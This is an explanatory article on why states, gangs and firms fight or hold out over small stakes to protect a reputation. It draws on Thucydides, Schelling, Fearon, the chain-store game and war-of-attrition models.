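# Fighting to Protect a Reputation: When It Causes or Prolongs Conflict

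## What does it mean to fight for a reputation?

People, gangs and states sometimes fight over things they care little about because they expect that giving way would bring further demands. Political scientists call this fighting for a reputation, and they usually mean a reputation that makes others hesitate to challenge you. A classic statement of this motive comes from Athens on the eve of the Peloponnesian War (431–404 BCE), which Athens and its allies fought against Sparta and its allies.

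Athens had banned the people of Megara, a small neighboring city, from its harbors and its market. Sparta sent envoys with several demands, including that Athens lift its siege of the city of Potidaea. But according to Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation), the envoys made it plain that revoking the decree against Megara might be enough to prevent war. Some speakers in the Athenian assembly thought it foolish to let a trade ban stand in the way of peace. Pericles, the city's leading statesman, told the Athenians that they would not be going to war over a trifle, because the decree held "the whole seal and trial of your resolution." If they gave way, Thucydides has him say, Sparta would know they had done so out of fear and would at once demand something greater, but a firm refusal would teach the Spartans to treat them as equals.

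Pericles proposed a counteroffer rather than a flat refusal. Athens would open its market to Megara if Sparta suspended its own laws against foreigners from Athens and its allies, and it would submit the other complaints to arbitration. In Thucydides, he calls this answer fitting to the city's "dignity." The assembly voted as he advised and replied that Athens would do nothing "on command." The envoys went home, and Thucydides records that no more came.

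Ancient writers disagreed about how much the decree contributed to the war. The Spartans had already voted for war before these embassies, and Thucydides thought they did so mainly because they feared the growth of Athenian power. In *Pericles* (1916 translation), written some five centuries later, Plutarch thought the war would probably not have come if the Athenians had rescinded the decree. Thucydides lived through the war and is the better witness. If he is right, the quarrel over Megara at most triggered a war that had larger causes, and Pericles may have been correct that another demand would follow.

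### The vocabulary

Writers on this subject use "honor," "face," "prestige" and "credibility" almost interchangeably. In *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) think this confusion has held back the whole field, and they try to give each word a distinct meaning.

Resolve is the willingness to accept the losses and risks of a fight rather than give way. It differs from both strength and aggressiveness. In *Resolve, Reputation, and War*, Dafoe (2012) measures it once a crisis has begun, as the probability that a state in a dispute will go on to use force. A weak state may avoid nearly every dispute but be very unlikely to back down in the few it enters, while a powerful state may start many disputes to find out who resists, then drop some of those that meet resistance.

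A reputation is a belief that others hold about an actor because of what it did in the past. A reputation for resolve is the belief that the actor is unlikely to back down in a certain class of disputes. For example, a government that never yields on its own borders may have no reputation for resolve in defending distant allies. Reputations also differ in what observers learn about the actor. Athens debated its policy in the open, so Sparta could hardly mistake how little the Athenians cared about Megarian traders. On Dafoe's reading, Pericles wanted to protect the belief that Athens holds to a position once it has taken one.

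Credibility is the extent to which others believe that an actor will carry out its threats and commitments. It can come from the actor's reputation or from an obvious interest in following through. For example, almost any government's threat to defend its own capital is credible, whatever it did in past disputes.

Face is a person's or state's belief about how much deference others will show them. Public concessions damage face, in large part because they are public. Dafoe and colleagues cite the game theorist Barry O'Neill's point that a humiliation hurts far less when witnesses do not know whether anyone else saw it.

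Honor is a person's worth in their own eyes and in the eyes of their group. Its content varies between cultures, but it generally includes a readiness to answer wrongs with force. People value honor for itself, while a calculating government might value a reputation only for what it brings. In practice, these motives are hard to distinguish. If someone feels bound to avenge every insult, whatever the consequences, their threats are very believable, so a code that seems irrational can serve rational ends. Dafoe and colleagues call the debate over which motive is at work "largely futile."

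Status is recognized rank, which one actor can gain only if another loses some. Historians' tallies of wars fought for "prestige" often mix status with reputation. The political scientist Ned Lebow, for instance, counted standing or revenge as the prime motive in 73 of 94 wars, and Dafoe cites this figure to show how common reputational motives are. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems that states reasoned as Pericles did, because a state can want rank or revenge without aiming to deter the next challenger.

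Two separate things were at stake in the Megarian quarrel. The issue stake is what the thing in dispute is worth in itself. For Athens, that thing was the exclusion of one small city's traders. The reputational stake is how standing firm or giving way today affects the outcomes of later disputes. Oddly, Pericles argued almost entirely from the reputational stake.

The size of that stake depends on what onlookers think is being tested. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the Senkaku islands, which Japan and China both claim (the Chinese name is Diaoyu). If nobody believes that the American promise to defend Japan covers the islands, the United States loses little by staying out of a fight over them. If China, Japan or even governments in Latin America believe that it does, the United States loses much more by staying out. A leader who announces that the nation's credibility is at stake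 can therefore help to raise the stake.

### Schelling's defense of face

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize for his game-theoretic work on conflict, made the best-known modern defense of fighting to protect a reputation in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Conversable Economist's *Fighting in a Canoe* (2022) reprints the passages. In *Contra Schelling*, Womack calls Schelling's book the clearest argument for the logic behind American and Russian coercive diplomacy, though Womack thinks the world has outgrown it.

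Schelling grants that false pride tempts governments into foolish risks, such as bullying a small country that has insulted them. But he distinguishes a more serious kind of face, which consists of other leaders' beliefs about how a country can be expected to behave. (This use of the word differs from the one above; his "face" is a sort of reputation.) That kind, he writes, is "one of the few things worth fighting over." Hardly any place is worth a major war by itself, least of all when an opponent takes it slice by slice, but a country's commitments depend on one another. If the United States yielded on Cuba and then on Puerto Rico, Schelling says, it might struggle to persuade the Soviets that it would go to war over Key West. Early firmness may even help the other side, which might otherwise keep pushing until it ran into a war that neither government wanted.

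He then applies this to the Korean War of 1950–53. He writes that some thirty thousand Americans died there more for the face of their country and the United Nations than for the fate of the South Koreans, and that the loss was "undoubtedly worth it."

"Undoubtedly" is a strong word for that calculation. Schelling counts only the American dead, and he weighs them against the war's effect on Soviet expectations. He calls those expectations one of the United States' most valuable assets but does not try to measure the effect. Whether the war was worth it also depends on whose stakes one counts, since for the South Koreans the issue stake was their country.

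Schelling did not think every fight for face was worthwhile. He warned against attaching face to an unworthy enterprise, and he thought it just as important to help an opponent detach *his* prestige from a dispute so that he can back down. Colgan, Martínez Machain and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XI-10*, compare Schelling's verdict on Korea with Barack Obama's decision in 2013 not to strike Syria after its government crossed Obama's "red line" by using chemical weapons. They read the decision as implicit disagreement with Schelling.

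Critics go further and say that leaders greatly overestimate how much observers infer from their past conduct. The political scientists Ted Hopf, Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press each searched the records of past crises and found little sign that governments judged an opponent's credibility by its earlier conduct. Dafoe and colleagues reply that such records are unlikely to show this reasoning, since officials seldom write down what they all take for granted.

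### Fearon's puzzle

If Schelling is right that a reputation can be worth a war, we still need to explain why the war happens. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that fighting destroys things that both sides value. Whatever terms a war ends on, both sides would have done better to agree to them beforehand and keep the lives and the money. Even if each side expected to gain more than it lost, that would not explain why they fought, because a bargain could have given each of them the same gain with smaller losses.

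In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each state. Any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 gives both states more than $30, so both would do better than by fighting.

In the general version, the whole prize counts as 1, state A wins a war with probability *p*, and the war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> on the same scale. Both sides prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. A state with a 70 percent chance of winning should therefore get roughly 70 percent of the prize without fighting. The width of the range is the sum of the two sides' costs, so a more destructive war leaves more deals that both sides would prefer to fighting.

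The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the thing in dispute can be divided. Fearon doubts that the last assumption fails very often, because states can add money or other issues to a deal.

Fearon finds two explanations convincing for why states fight instead of reaching a bargain. One is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, for example when one of them is growing stronger and will be tempted to reopen it. The other is that leaders know things about their own strength and willingness to fight that nobody else can see, and have good reason to lie about them.

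Reputation belongs under the second answer. A government cannot prove its resolve by announcing it, because an irresolute government would make the same announcement. Fighting is more convincing because an irresolute government would be unwilling to accept the harm of war. Fearon argues that if a deal in one dispute would lead other states to conclude that a leader is unwilling to bear the harm of using force, that leader may choose a destructive war over the losses that would follow from conceding. He notes that people sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. The same reasoning applies to a small nation that fights a large one, expecting to lose, to become known as hard to subjugate, as the Finns did against the Soviet Union and the Chechens did against Russia.

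A small change to the $100 example brings this out. Say that onlookers would read any compromise as weakness, that this would cost each side $25 in later disputes, and that fighting would spare them the loss, win or lose. Each side now needs at least $55 before it will settle, and $100 does not stretch to two shares of $55. The prize is no bigger than before and the war is no cheaper, but the two sides have no deal left to make, purely because of what third parties would conclude from one. (The $25 is an assumption here; how a reputational stake gets to be that large next to the issue stake is a matter for game theory.)

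### What "unnecessary" can mean

People who object to fights over reputation often call them unnecessary. They can mean at least three things by this, and evidence for one may not support the others.

They may mean that both sides would have preferred a settlement that was available to them. This test comes from Fearon's puzzle. A settlement is available only if both sides can find it, trust it, and accept it after considering the effect on their reputations. In the original $100 example, any war fails the test because better deals were available. Once onlookers punish compromise, there may be no such deal, and a war can pass. In the Athenian case, a proposed exchange would have traded the Megarian ban against Sparta's laws on foreigners. On Plutarch's account of the causes, something like it should have kept the peace. But if Sparta's trouble was the growth of Athens, no bargain about market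 access would have solved it, because Athens could not credibly promise to stop growing.

They may instead mean that one side lost more in the fight than it gained from its reputation. This can be true of one side in a war and not the other. Schelling judged that the United States gained more than it lost in Korea. Press, whom Dafoe and colleagues quote and disagree with, holds that countries that fought to build a reputation for resolve "wasted" lives and money. A decision can be reasonable given what the leaders knew and still turn out badly, so a ruinous war does not by itself show that the choice to fight was a mistake when they made it.

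Or they may mean that the same reputation could have been protected with smaller losses. A war can win a state enough later deference to justify its losses and still be unnecessary in this sense, if a quieter arrangement would have secured that deference with less harm. Plutarch describes such an arrangement. When the Spartan envoys came about the decree, Pericles pleaded that a law forbade him to take down the tablet on which it was inscribed. An envoy named Polyalces told him to "turn the tablet to the wall," since no law forbade that. Athens could then have said publicly that it had revoked nothing.

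Pericles refused to turn the tablet to the wall. Plutarch reports that some people said he saw clearly that Sparta was testing how submissive Athens was, while others blamed his arrogance and love of strife. Whether the offer was worth anything depends on which explanation is right. If the Spartans were testing Athens, they would have learned as much from seeing the tablet turned as from seeing it taken down. Turning it could have saved face for Athens only among people who had not heard how that had come about.

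## How can a small stake justify a large fight?

In the last version of Fearon's example, a compromise would cost each side $25 in later disputes, which was enough to rule out peace. That $25 could come from many small disputes rather than one large one. Ten later disputes over $50 each would produce it if compromising today made a challenge in each just 5 percentage points more likely.

In general, fighting pays when

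*C* < *S* + Σ *d*<sup>*t*</sup> × *r*<sub>*t*</sub> × *v*<sub>*t*</sub>

Here *C* is the cost of the fight and *S* is the issue stake it secures. The sum runs over later disputes. For each one, *v*<sub>*t*</sub> is what the actor would lose if challenged, and *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is how much fighting now reduces the chance of that challenge. The discount factor *d* gives less weight to disputes further in the future.

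Suppose that the issue is worth 1, the actor would lose 20 in the fight, and the actor expects thirty later disputes worth 5 each. Leaving discounting aside for now, if fighting cuts the chance of each later challenge by 0.2, it saves the actor 30 × 0.2 × 5 = 30. Adding the issue itself brings the gain to 31, which is more than the loss of 20. If fighting cuts the chance of each challenge by only 0.05, it saves 7.5, and the total gain of 8.5 is less than the loss.

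The break-even point is a cut of about 0.13. Two advisers could agree about the issue, the losses from fighting and the number of future disputes, and still reach opposite conclusions because one thinks fighting deters a little more. Patience also matters, because if each later dispute counts 5 percent less than the one before it, the thirty disputes together count only as much as fifteen, and a cut of 0.2 is no longer enough.

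The sum grows with the number of potential challengers, so a government facing many possible separatist movements has more reason to fight the first one. But the formula takes *r* as given and does not explain why a fight over one issue should change anyone's expectations about another.

### The chain-store game

Economists met this problem when studying price wars. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) quotes F. M. Scherer's suggestion that a company might slash prices in one market to scare competitors away from its others. Reinhard Selten had shown that this strategy is surprisingly hard to justify.

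In Selten's game, a chain store has branches in several towns, and in each town a different rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The rivals decide one after another, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a rival stays out, it gets 0 and the store earns *a*, which is more than 1. If the rival enters and the store tolerates it, the store earns 0 and the rival earns *b*, which is between 0 and 1. If the store starts a price war instead, it loses 1 and the rival loses 1 − *b*. In the example used here, *a* = 2 and *b* = ½.

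With 20 towns, fighting the first rival costs the store 1, and if that scared off the other 19 rivals, the store would earn 38. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* sets out a counterargument for 20 markets, which works backward from the last town. There, the store has no later rivals to deter, so it will not fight, and the rival enters. In the 19th town, the store cannot gain by fighting, because everyone already knows that it will give way in the 20th, so it gives way there too. The same reasoning applies to the 18th town and every town before it. All 20 rivals enter, the store never fights, and it earns nothing.

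Selten called this the chain-store paradox. The logic requires everyone to know exactly what the store gains and loses by fighting. Kreps and Wilson relaxed this requirement, as did Milgrom and Roberts (1982) in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. Both pairs found that fighting early rivals can be rational, even when each fight loses money by itself, because the reputation keeps others out.

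In Kreps and Wilson's version, the rivals think there is a small chance that the store is tough. A tough store does better by fighting than by giving way, perhaps because its costs are unusually low or its owner enjoys a fight, so it fights every rival that enters. An ordinary store would rather give way in any single town, but it can now imitate a tough one until it first gives way. Everyone then knows it is ordinary, Selten's argument applies again, and all the remaining rivals enter.

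Even a small doubt about whether the store is tough can keep early rivals out. With *b* = ½, a rival gains as much from an easy entry as it loses in a price war, so it enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half. If it enters and the store fights, everyone must at least double their estimate that the store is tough. This follows from Bayes' rule, because a tough store was certain to fight, while the overall chance of a fight was at most one half. If the estimate starts at 10 percent, three such fights bring it to at least 80 percent, and no further rival will enter. When many towns remain, even an ordinary store would willingly accept the losses from three price wars to reach that point. It would therefore fight any early rival, and the early rivals, knowing this, stay out.

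A rival stays out if it thinks the chance that the store is tough is greater than *b*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of towns left, including its own. With *b* = ½, the threshold is 50 percent in the last town, 25 percent with two towns left, 12.5 percent with three and 6.25 percent with four. A 10 percent chance that the store is tough therefore keeps out every rival until three towns are left. In a chain of 20, the first 17 rivals stay away and an ordinary store can expect to earn 34, compared with nothing in Selten's argument. Kreps and Wilson point out that even a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough when more than ten towns remain.

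The bluff starts to fail in the 18th town, where the rival enters. An ordinary store now fights one time in three. If it fights, rivals' estimate of the chance that it is tough rises from 10 to 25 percent, since 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓) = 0.25. At 25 percent, the next rival is indifferent between entering and staying out.

Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that a store can deter its rivals even if they all know it is ordinary, as long as none of them is sure that the others know it. Each rival then expects the store to fight in order to deter the others. This makes the model easier to apply to governments, whose lack of interest in a remote place is often well known.

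The result depends on strong assumptions. A store that is impatient enough gives way to the first rival that enters. (With *a* = 2, this happens when the store values earnings in the next town at less than a third of earnings now.) Kreps and Wilson also assume that nobody takes fighting as a sign of weakness. They found that without this assumption, even a tough store may give way. They acknowledge that in their model a single concession destroys a reputation, which makes the reputation more valuable. A government that abandons one outpost may still fight for the next, and if observers understand this, it has less to lose by abandoning the first.

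Their most damaging admission is that they suspect an analyst could get almost any behavior out of such a game by choosing the right small doubt. The model therefore shows that a rational actor *can* fight over something trivial to protect its reputation, but it is little help in judging whether a particular government was right to do so.

### Why deterrence in the model prevents most fights

An ordinary store that follows this strategy in the 20-town example will fight about 0.4 price wars on average. It makes almost all of its profit in towns where rivals stay out because they believe its threat to fight.

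The chain-store game is much better at explaining why potential challengers hold back than at explaining wars. To get frequent and damaging fights, we have to add something to the game.

One possible explanation is that challengers make mistakes. Suppose the first rival badly underestimates the store and enters. The store will certainly fight, because it would rather lose 1 in this town than give up the 32 it can expect from the next sixteen towns. The fight doesn't improve its reputation, because an ordinary store and a tough one would both have fought at that point, so the other rivals learn nothing from it. It only prevents the damage that a concession would have done. If later rivals make the same mistake, the store has to fight them too, and it can end up in a series of price wars, each worth fighting when it began.

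Unclear records could have a similar effect. If later rivals cannot tell whether the store fought or why it stopped, one price war deters fewer of them, and the store may need to repeat it. However, unclear records also lower *r* in the formula above. If rivals can learn almost nothing from a fight, the store has little reason to fight to deter them.

Fights also become more likely when both sides have a reputation to protect. A rival that faces the store only once has little reason to pretend to be tough, but one that will face it many times may want to look tough too. Kreps and Wilson show that the two can then get stuck in a standoff that costs them both money.

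### How the stake grows during a crisis

A chain store makes a new decision in each town, but leaders in an international crisis can make a concession more damaging as the crisis continues. If they make a threat and then retreat, observers learn more about them than if they had stayed silent.

Suppose observers think a government is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute. They expect a resolute government to issue a public threat over some island 60 percent of the time, and an irresolute one 40 percent of the time. If the government stays silent, their estimate that it is resolute falls only from 50 to 40 percent, since it may simply not care about the island. If it makes the threat, the estimate rises to 60 percent. Suppose also that resolute governments back down after 5 percent of their threats, and irresolute ones after 60 percent. If the government makes the threat and then backs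 down, the estimate drops to 11 percent. The threat has therefore made the island much harder to give up, even though the island is worth no more than before.

Dafoe studies this process with a three-move game in which two states want the same prize. The first state can drop the matter without harming its reputation, or make a threat. The threat puts both reputations at stake, so whichever side concedes after that loses reputation as well as the prize. The second state can concede or use force. If it uses force, the first state can concede or go to war. Each side knows how much a war would hurt it but can only guess how much it would hurt the other.

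At the last move, the first state goes to war if *c* < *πv* + *R*, where *c* is its losses from fighting, *π* its chance of winning, *v* the value of the prize and *R* the damage to its reputation from backing down. With an even chance of winning a prize worth 2, and no reputation at stake, the state would fight if its losses were below 1. If backing down would also damage its reputation by 4, it would fight if its losses were below 5. Dafoe treats *R* as given rather than deriving it from what observers learn. The game therefore describes how leaders behave if they expect to lose reputation by conceding, whether or not they are right.

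Dafoe finds that leaders who care more about their reputation may make more threats or fewer, depending on the circumstances. They have more to lose from a failed bluff, which makes them cautious. If rivals cannot tell how much a leader cares, caution is the only effect, and such leaders make fewer threats. If rivals can tell, they are more likely to back down, which makes threatening them more attractive. Which effect is larger then depends on a technical assumption about how likely different costs of war are. When Dafoe assumed that every cost within a range was equally likely, leaders who cared more made more threats. When he assumed a bell-shaped distribution, they usually made fewer.

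Fewer rivals challenge a leader who is known to care about reputation. Those who do are more willing to fight, because rivals hoping for an easy concession stay away.

Dafoe uses the game to make four predictions about disputes that have already turned military. Leaders who care more about their reputation should be more likely to use force. Their disputes should last longer, kill more people and end more often in victory for their side. The prediction about victory is the weakest. In one version of the game, it failed for three of the nine sets of values he tried. He makes no prediction about defeats, because these leaders back down less often but may also lose more of the wars that follow.

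A leader who cares a great deal about reputation might escalate nearly every dispute and still fight fewer wars overall than other leaders, because few rivals dare to start a dispute. Dafoe tested the predictions with American presidents and with leaders new to office, and he had to account for the disputes that never began.

### When onlookers side with whoever looks stronger

In the chain-store game, a reputation is useful because it frightens off challengers. *Better Feared than Loved* (Long, 2015) instead considers two parties competing for the support of a population that sides with whoever looks tougher. The parties could be princes who want the loyalty of the same nobles, or gangs that sell protection in the same neighborhood.

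Long's game has two periods. In each period the population produces a surplus, which it divides between the parties according to their reputations. In the simplest version, a party's share is the estimated chance that it is tough, divided by the sum of that estimate for both parties. Either party can start a fight, which destroys that period's surplus. A tough party is more likely to beat a weak one, so people revise their estimates when they see who won. Neither party wants to fight in the second period, because a better reputation would come too late to be useful.

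Suppose first that neither gang knows how its own strength compares with its rival's. People think the less feared gang has a 2 percent chance of being tough and the other a 20 percent chance. Assume that a tough gang always beats a weak one, that evenly matched gangs have equal chances, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. If the less feared gang keeps the peace, it gets about 9 percent of the surplus in each period, which is worth 0.17 in total. If it attacks, it has a 41 percent chance of winning, and a win would raise its share in the second period to 90 percent. A loss would only cut that share from 9 percent to 1 percent. Attacking is therefore worth 0.34, twice as much as peace. Long describes this motive as proving people wrong.

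A gang that is already feared has no such reason to attack. But it may have one if each gang knows its own toughness. Tough gangs expect to win more often, so they are more willing to attack. People who expect a tough gang to attack will then see staying peaceful as a sign of weakness.

In another case with the same assumptions, people think one gang has a 60 percent chance of being tough and its rival 50 percent. If nobody expects a fight, the more feared gang takes 55 percent of the surplus in both periods, worth a total of 1.04, and prefers peace. If people instead expect that gang, when it is tough, to attack 79 percent of the time, they respond to peace by cutting their estimate from 60 to 24 percent, and its share falls to about a third. Peace is then worth only 0.62 to it, the same as attacking. A tough gang therefore loses nothing by attacking as often as people expect, and the overall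 chance of a fight is 47 percent. Long calls this fighting to save face.

In Long's example, the gangs may fight even though neither has misjudged the other. Peace and violence are both equilibria, meaning that neither gang could do better by changing its behavior alone. With their strength and the money at stake unchanged, the two gangs may live in peace or face nearly even odds of a fight, depending only on what the neighborhood would conclude from a peaceful year.

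In Long's game, the gangs have no way to buy each other off. A gang could promise to pay its rival for keeping the peace, but it would have the money only after the peace had held, and by then it would have no reason to pay. Long acknowledges that this is partly because the game has only two periods. In a longer game, the threat of a fight might be enough to secure regular payments, as it was for the Vikings, who collected Danegeld from the Anglo-Saxons in return for not attacking.

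## Why do standoffs over reputation last so long?

Long's gangs fight at most once, and the fight has a winner. Strikes, sieges and diplomatic standoffs instead go on until one side gives up, and every extra week harms both sides. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974) to explain how animals settle disputes by display, threatening each other without a real fight until one of them leaves.

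Suppose two governments each lose *c* a month in a standoff, and the one that holds out longer wins a prize worth *V*. If one planned to quit after four months, the other would wait four months and a day, so the first would do better to quit immediately. In a stable solution where both sides hold out, the date when each side would quit therefore has to be unpredictable.

A government will leave its quitting date to chance only if waiting a little longer gains it exactly as much as it costs. Another month costs *c*. It gains the government *V* multiplied by the chance that the other side quits during that month, so that chance must be *c*/*V*. The same reasoning applies to both governments, so each of them quits at a rate of *c*/*V*. The standoff therefore ends at a rate of 2*c*/*V* and lasts *V*/2*c* months on average. Together the two governments lose 2*c* a month, so their average joint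 loss is

2*c* × *V*/2*c* = *V*

On average, the two sides together spend as much as the prize is worth. Each side wins half the time and spends an average of *V*/2, so neither can expect to do better than if it had quit on the first day.

Maynard Smith showed that this pattern is evolutionarily stable, meaning natural selection would not favor a rare mutant with a different rule. The lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) derive the same result from a theorem of Bishop and Cannings, which implies that in a stable mixture, every length of stay must do equally well.

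### Adding a reputation

Maynard Smith noticed that his result looks absurd if the prize is food, since animals that used all the energy from their food to fight would starve. He answered that *V* is the difference between winning and losing, such as the energy the loser must use to find another meal or the benefit of a higher place in a pecking order.

What a government gains by winning rather than conceding includes the reputational stake, *R*. Suppose the issue is worth 10, the reputational stake is 90 for each side, and each side loses 1 for every month the standoff lasts.

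| | Issue only (prize of 10) | Issue and reputation (prize of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which each side quits | 10% a month | 1% a month |
| Average length | 5 months | 50 months |
| Half of standoffs end within | 3.5 months | 35 months |
| One in twenty lasts longer than | 15 months | 150 months |
| Average joint loss | 10 | 100 |

With the reputational stake included, the governments lose ten times what the issue is worth, even though neither has miscalculated.

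Much of the 90 is a transfer from one side to the other. Suppose the winner's standing rises by 45 and the loser's falls by 45. The difference between winning and losing is then 90 for each government, but their combined standing doesn't change. The average winner gets 10 from the issue and 45 in standing and spends 50, for a net gain of 5. The average loser loses 45 in standing and also spends 50, for a net loss of 95. If they had tossed a coin for the issue on the first day, each could have expected to gain 5.

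If the winner's new reputation prevents later fights, its future opponents may also be better off, so reputation is not always a pure transfer from one side to the other. But a government deciding whether to hold out for another month considers only its own stake, which is 100 no matter how much of it comes at the other side's expense.

### Past losses and the decision to continue

After 40 months, each government has lost four times what the issue is worth, but both may still be thinking clearly. Quitting would not recover those losses, and each government faces the same choice as it did at the start. Holding out for another month means losing 1 more for a 1 percent chance of winning 100. On average, the standoff will last another 50 months.

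A long fight alone therefore proves neither irrationality nor good judgment. In this model, staying and quitting are equally good at every moment, so a government that stayed only because it could not bear to accept its losses might look the same as one that had weighed its options.

In the basic model, the sides quit at a constant rate. If they instead become less likely to quit as their losses mount, those losses may be what keeps them fighting, but private information could produce the same pattern. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) study a version in which each side privately knows how much it values the prize. If the sides that value it least quit early, those that remain are increasingly the ones that value it highly, so quitting becomes rarer over time even if nobody cares about past losses.

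It is also hard to tell from the sides' behavior how close a standoff is to ending. Maynard Smith argued that contestants should not reveal how long they will continue. An announcement alone would be worthless, as in Fearon's account, and an honest sign of weakening would encourage the opponent to wait. He cites a study of Siamese fighting fish in which contests varied greatly in length and the eventual winners and losers behaved much the same until near the end.

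### Why some standoffs end at once

A long standoff is one of many solutions to the war of attrition game. If one government is sure that the other will hold out for a very long time, it should concede immediately, and the other never has to prove that it would have held out. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) show in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* that an immediate concession of this kind is an equilibrium in nearly all the economic applications of the game.

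A difference that gives neither side an advantage can determine who concedes. Maynard Smith considered animals that can see which of them reached a territory first. A rule that the later arrival leaves is stable even if arriving first gives no advantage in a fight, and so is the opposite rule. Among governments, a shared presumption in favor of whoever already holds a place could prevent a standoff in the same way. But it would have to be clear who held the place first, which is often what the governments are arguing about.

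The basic model also implies that when the stakes are unequal, the government with less at stake is more likely to win, which is hard to believe of real disputes. Suppose winning is worth 100 to one government and 10 to the other, and each loses 1 a month during the standoff. In the model, each government must quit at a rate that keeps its opponent indifferent between quitting and holding out. The government with more at stake therefore quits at a rate of 10 percent a month and the other at 1 percent, so the government with less at stake wins ten times out of eleven.

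### When either side might be obstinate

A small doubt about each side's character removes this strange result. In the chain-store game, only the store might be tough, but Kreps and Wilson also analyze a version in which the store faces a single rival repeatedly and either side might be tough. A tough rival keeps entering the market even when a price war is certain, and an ordinary rival can imitate a tough one.

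The result is a game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to yield and both do worst if neither does. The player that yields first reveals that it was bluffing and loses the market for the rest of the game. At each moment, an ordinary player therefore has a small chance of giving in and a large chance of holding out a little longer. Each round in which neither yields makes both look more likely to be tough.

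The starting beliefs determine who may give in immediately. Suppose each side in the earlier 20-town example thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other is tough, and the payoffs are the same as before. The rival is in the weaker position because the store has more to gain relative to what it loses by fighting. In the continuous-time version of the game, the rival has about a 68 percent chance of giving in at the start. If it doesn't, the store raises its estimate that the rival is tough to 32 percent, and the two are then evenly matched. After nine-tenths of the game, only tough players are still fighting.

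*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two people dividing a sum of money. Each might be obstinate, demanding a fixed share and never accepting less, and an ordinary bargainer can pretend to be obstinate by making the same demand. When offers can be made frequently, showing any flexibility amounts to conceding, because an opponent who knows a bargainer is flexible will wait for them to give in. The negotiation therefore becomes a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will concede first.

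Abreu and Gul then work out which side is weaker by calculating how long each would have to hold out before its opponent became certain that it was obstinate. Without an immediate concession, this takes −ln(*z*)/*λ*, where *z* is the initial chance that the side is obstinate and *λ* is the rate at which it concedes. The side that would need longer is weaker. It must concede at the outset just often enough that, when it doesn't, its opponent becomes more confident that it is obstinate, and both sides would then reach certainty about each other at the same moment.

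Suppose two sides are alike except that one has a 5 percent chance of being obstinate and the other has a 1 percent chance. The side with the 1 percent chance yields immediately four times out of five. If it doesn't, the estimated chance that it is obstinate rises to 5 percent, and a long standoff can begin.

Under the same rule, if the governments with stakes of 100 and 10 each have a 1 percent chance of being obstinate, the one with less at stake concedes immediately about 98 percent of the time. This small doubt is enough to reverse the strange result, so the side that cares more usually wins without a fight.

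In Abreu and Gul's bargaining game, impatience and greed also weaken a side. Suppose one side demands 60 percent of the money and the other demands 80 percent, and they are otherwise alike, each with a 1 percent chance of being obstinate. The greedier side then concedes immediately nine times out of ten. Its opponent would get only 20 percent by conceding, so it loses little by holding out.

When two evenly matched sides both demand 60 percent, they lose more than 20 percent of the total value to delay. If both demand 80 percent, they lose more than 60 percent. But Abreu and Gul also show that if the bargainers have enough different demands to choose from, delay disappears as obstinacy becomes very rare, because they make demands that are nearly compatible. On this account, standoffs last long only if there is a real chance that some leaders are obstinate or if the dispute offers few moderate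 positions.

Abreu and Gul's bargainers care only about what their opponent thinks during the current negotiation. A government worried about later challengers also cares what those challengers will think, and *R* measures the effect on them. The two motives can reinforce each other, since *R* makes winning worth more and the chance that either side is obstinate gives each a way to win by waiting.

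### The dollar auction

Martin Shubik's *The Dollar Auction game* (1971) describes a party game that has become a standard illustration of escalation. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Conversable Economist (2011) describes a player who has bid 95 cents and then hears a bid of $1. If the player stops, they lose 95 cents, but if they win at $1.05, they lose only 5 cents. The other player soon faces the same choice, and the bidding goes past a dollar. Shubik, who recommended playing with a large crowd in high spirits, reported that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon.

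A player who ignores past losses may still have reason to bid again. Going from 95 cents to $1.05 costs another 10 cents and could win a dollar, so by the *c*/*V* rule it is worthwhile if the rival is more than 10 percent likely to stop. But players may overestimate that chance, or may not have considered it at all when they made their first bid.

Rational players in the dollar auction could sometimes pay more than a dollar in total, but Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) prove in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* that no equilibrium of the original game brings in more than the value of the prize on average. They also find that escalation can wipe out everything bidders hoped to gain when only two compete, whereas in some equilibria with three, the lowest bidder keeps outbidding the other two and all three keep some of the gains.

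If Shubik's totals were typical, his guests were overbidding, but bidding at a crowded party is weak evidence of how people behave when they have more time to think.

### What happened in laboratory wars of attrition

In the controlled experiments in *Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2008), however, people gave up sooner than theory predicts. The 282 participants, in Germany, competed in pairs for a prize of 100 points. In most sessions, the players watched their losses rise on a screen until one of them quit. Each player had a different cost per second and knew only the range of the opponent's. On average, players were willing to hold out for about 18 percent less time than in the theoretical equilibrium, and pairs spent about 21 percent less in total.

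When players instead chose their limits in advance, the shortfall in spending was about 11 percent. If watching losses accumulate had trapped people in the contest, we would expect the shortfall to be larger when they set limits in advance, not smaller.

Hörisch and Kirchkamp expected people to overspend in wars of attrition, because they usually do in other contests. They list ten earlier studies of contests in which spending more improves the chance of winning, and seven found that people spent too much. They also list five studies of auctions in which everyone pays their own bid and the highest bidder wins, and four found the same. In a war of attrition, by contrast, the winner stops paying as soon as the loser quits.

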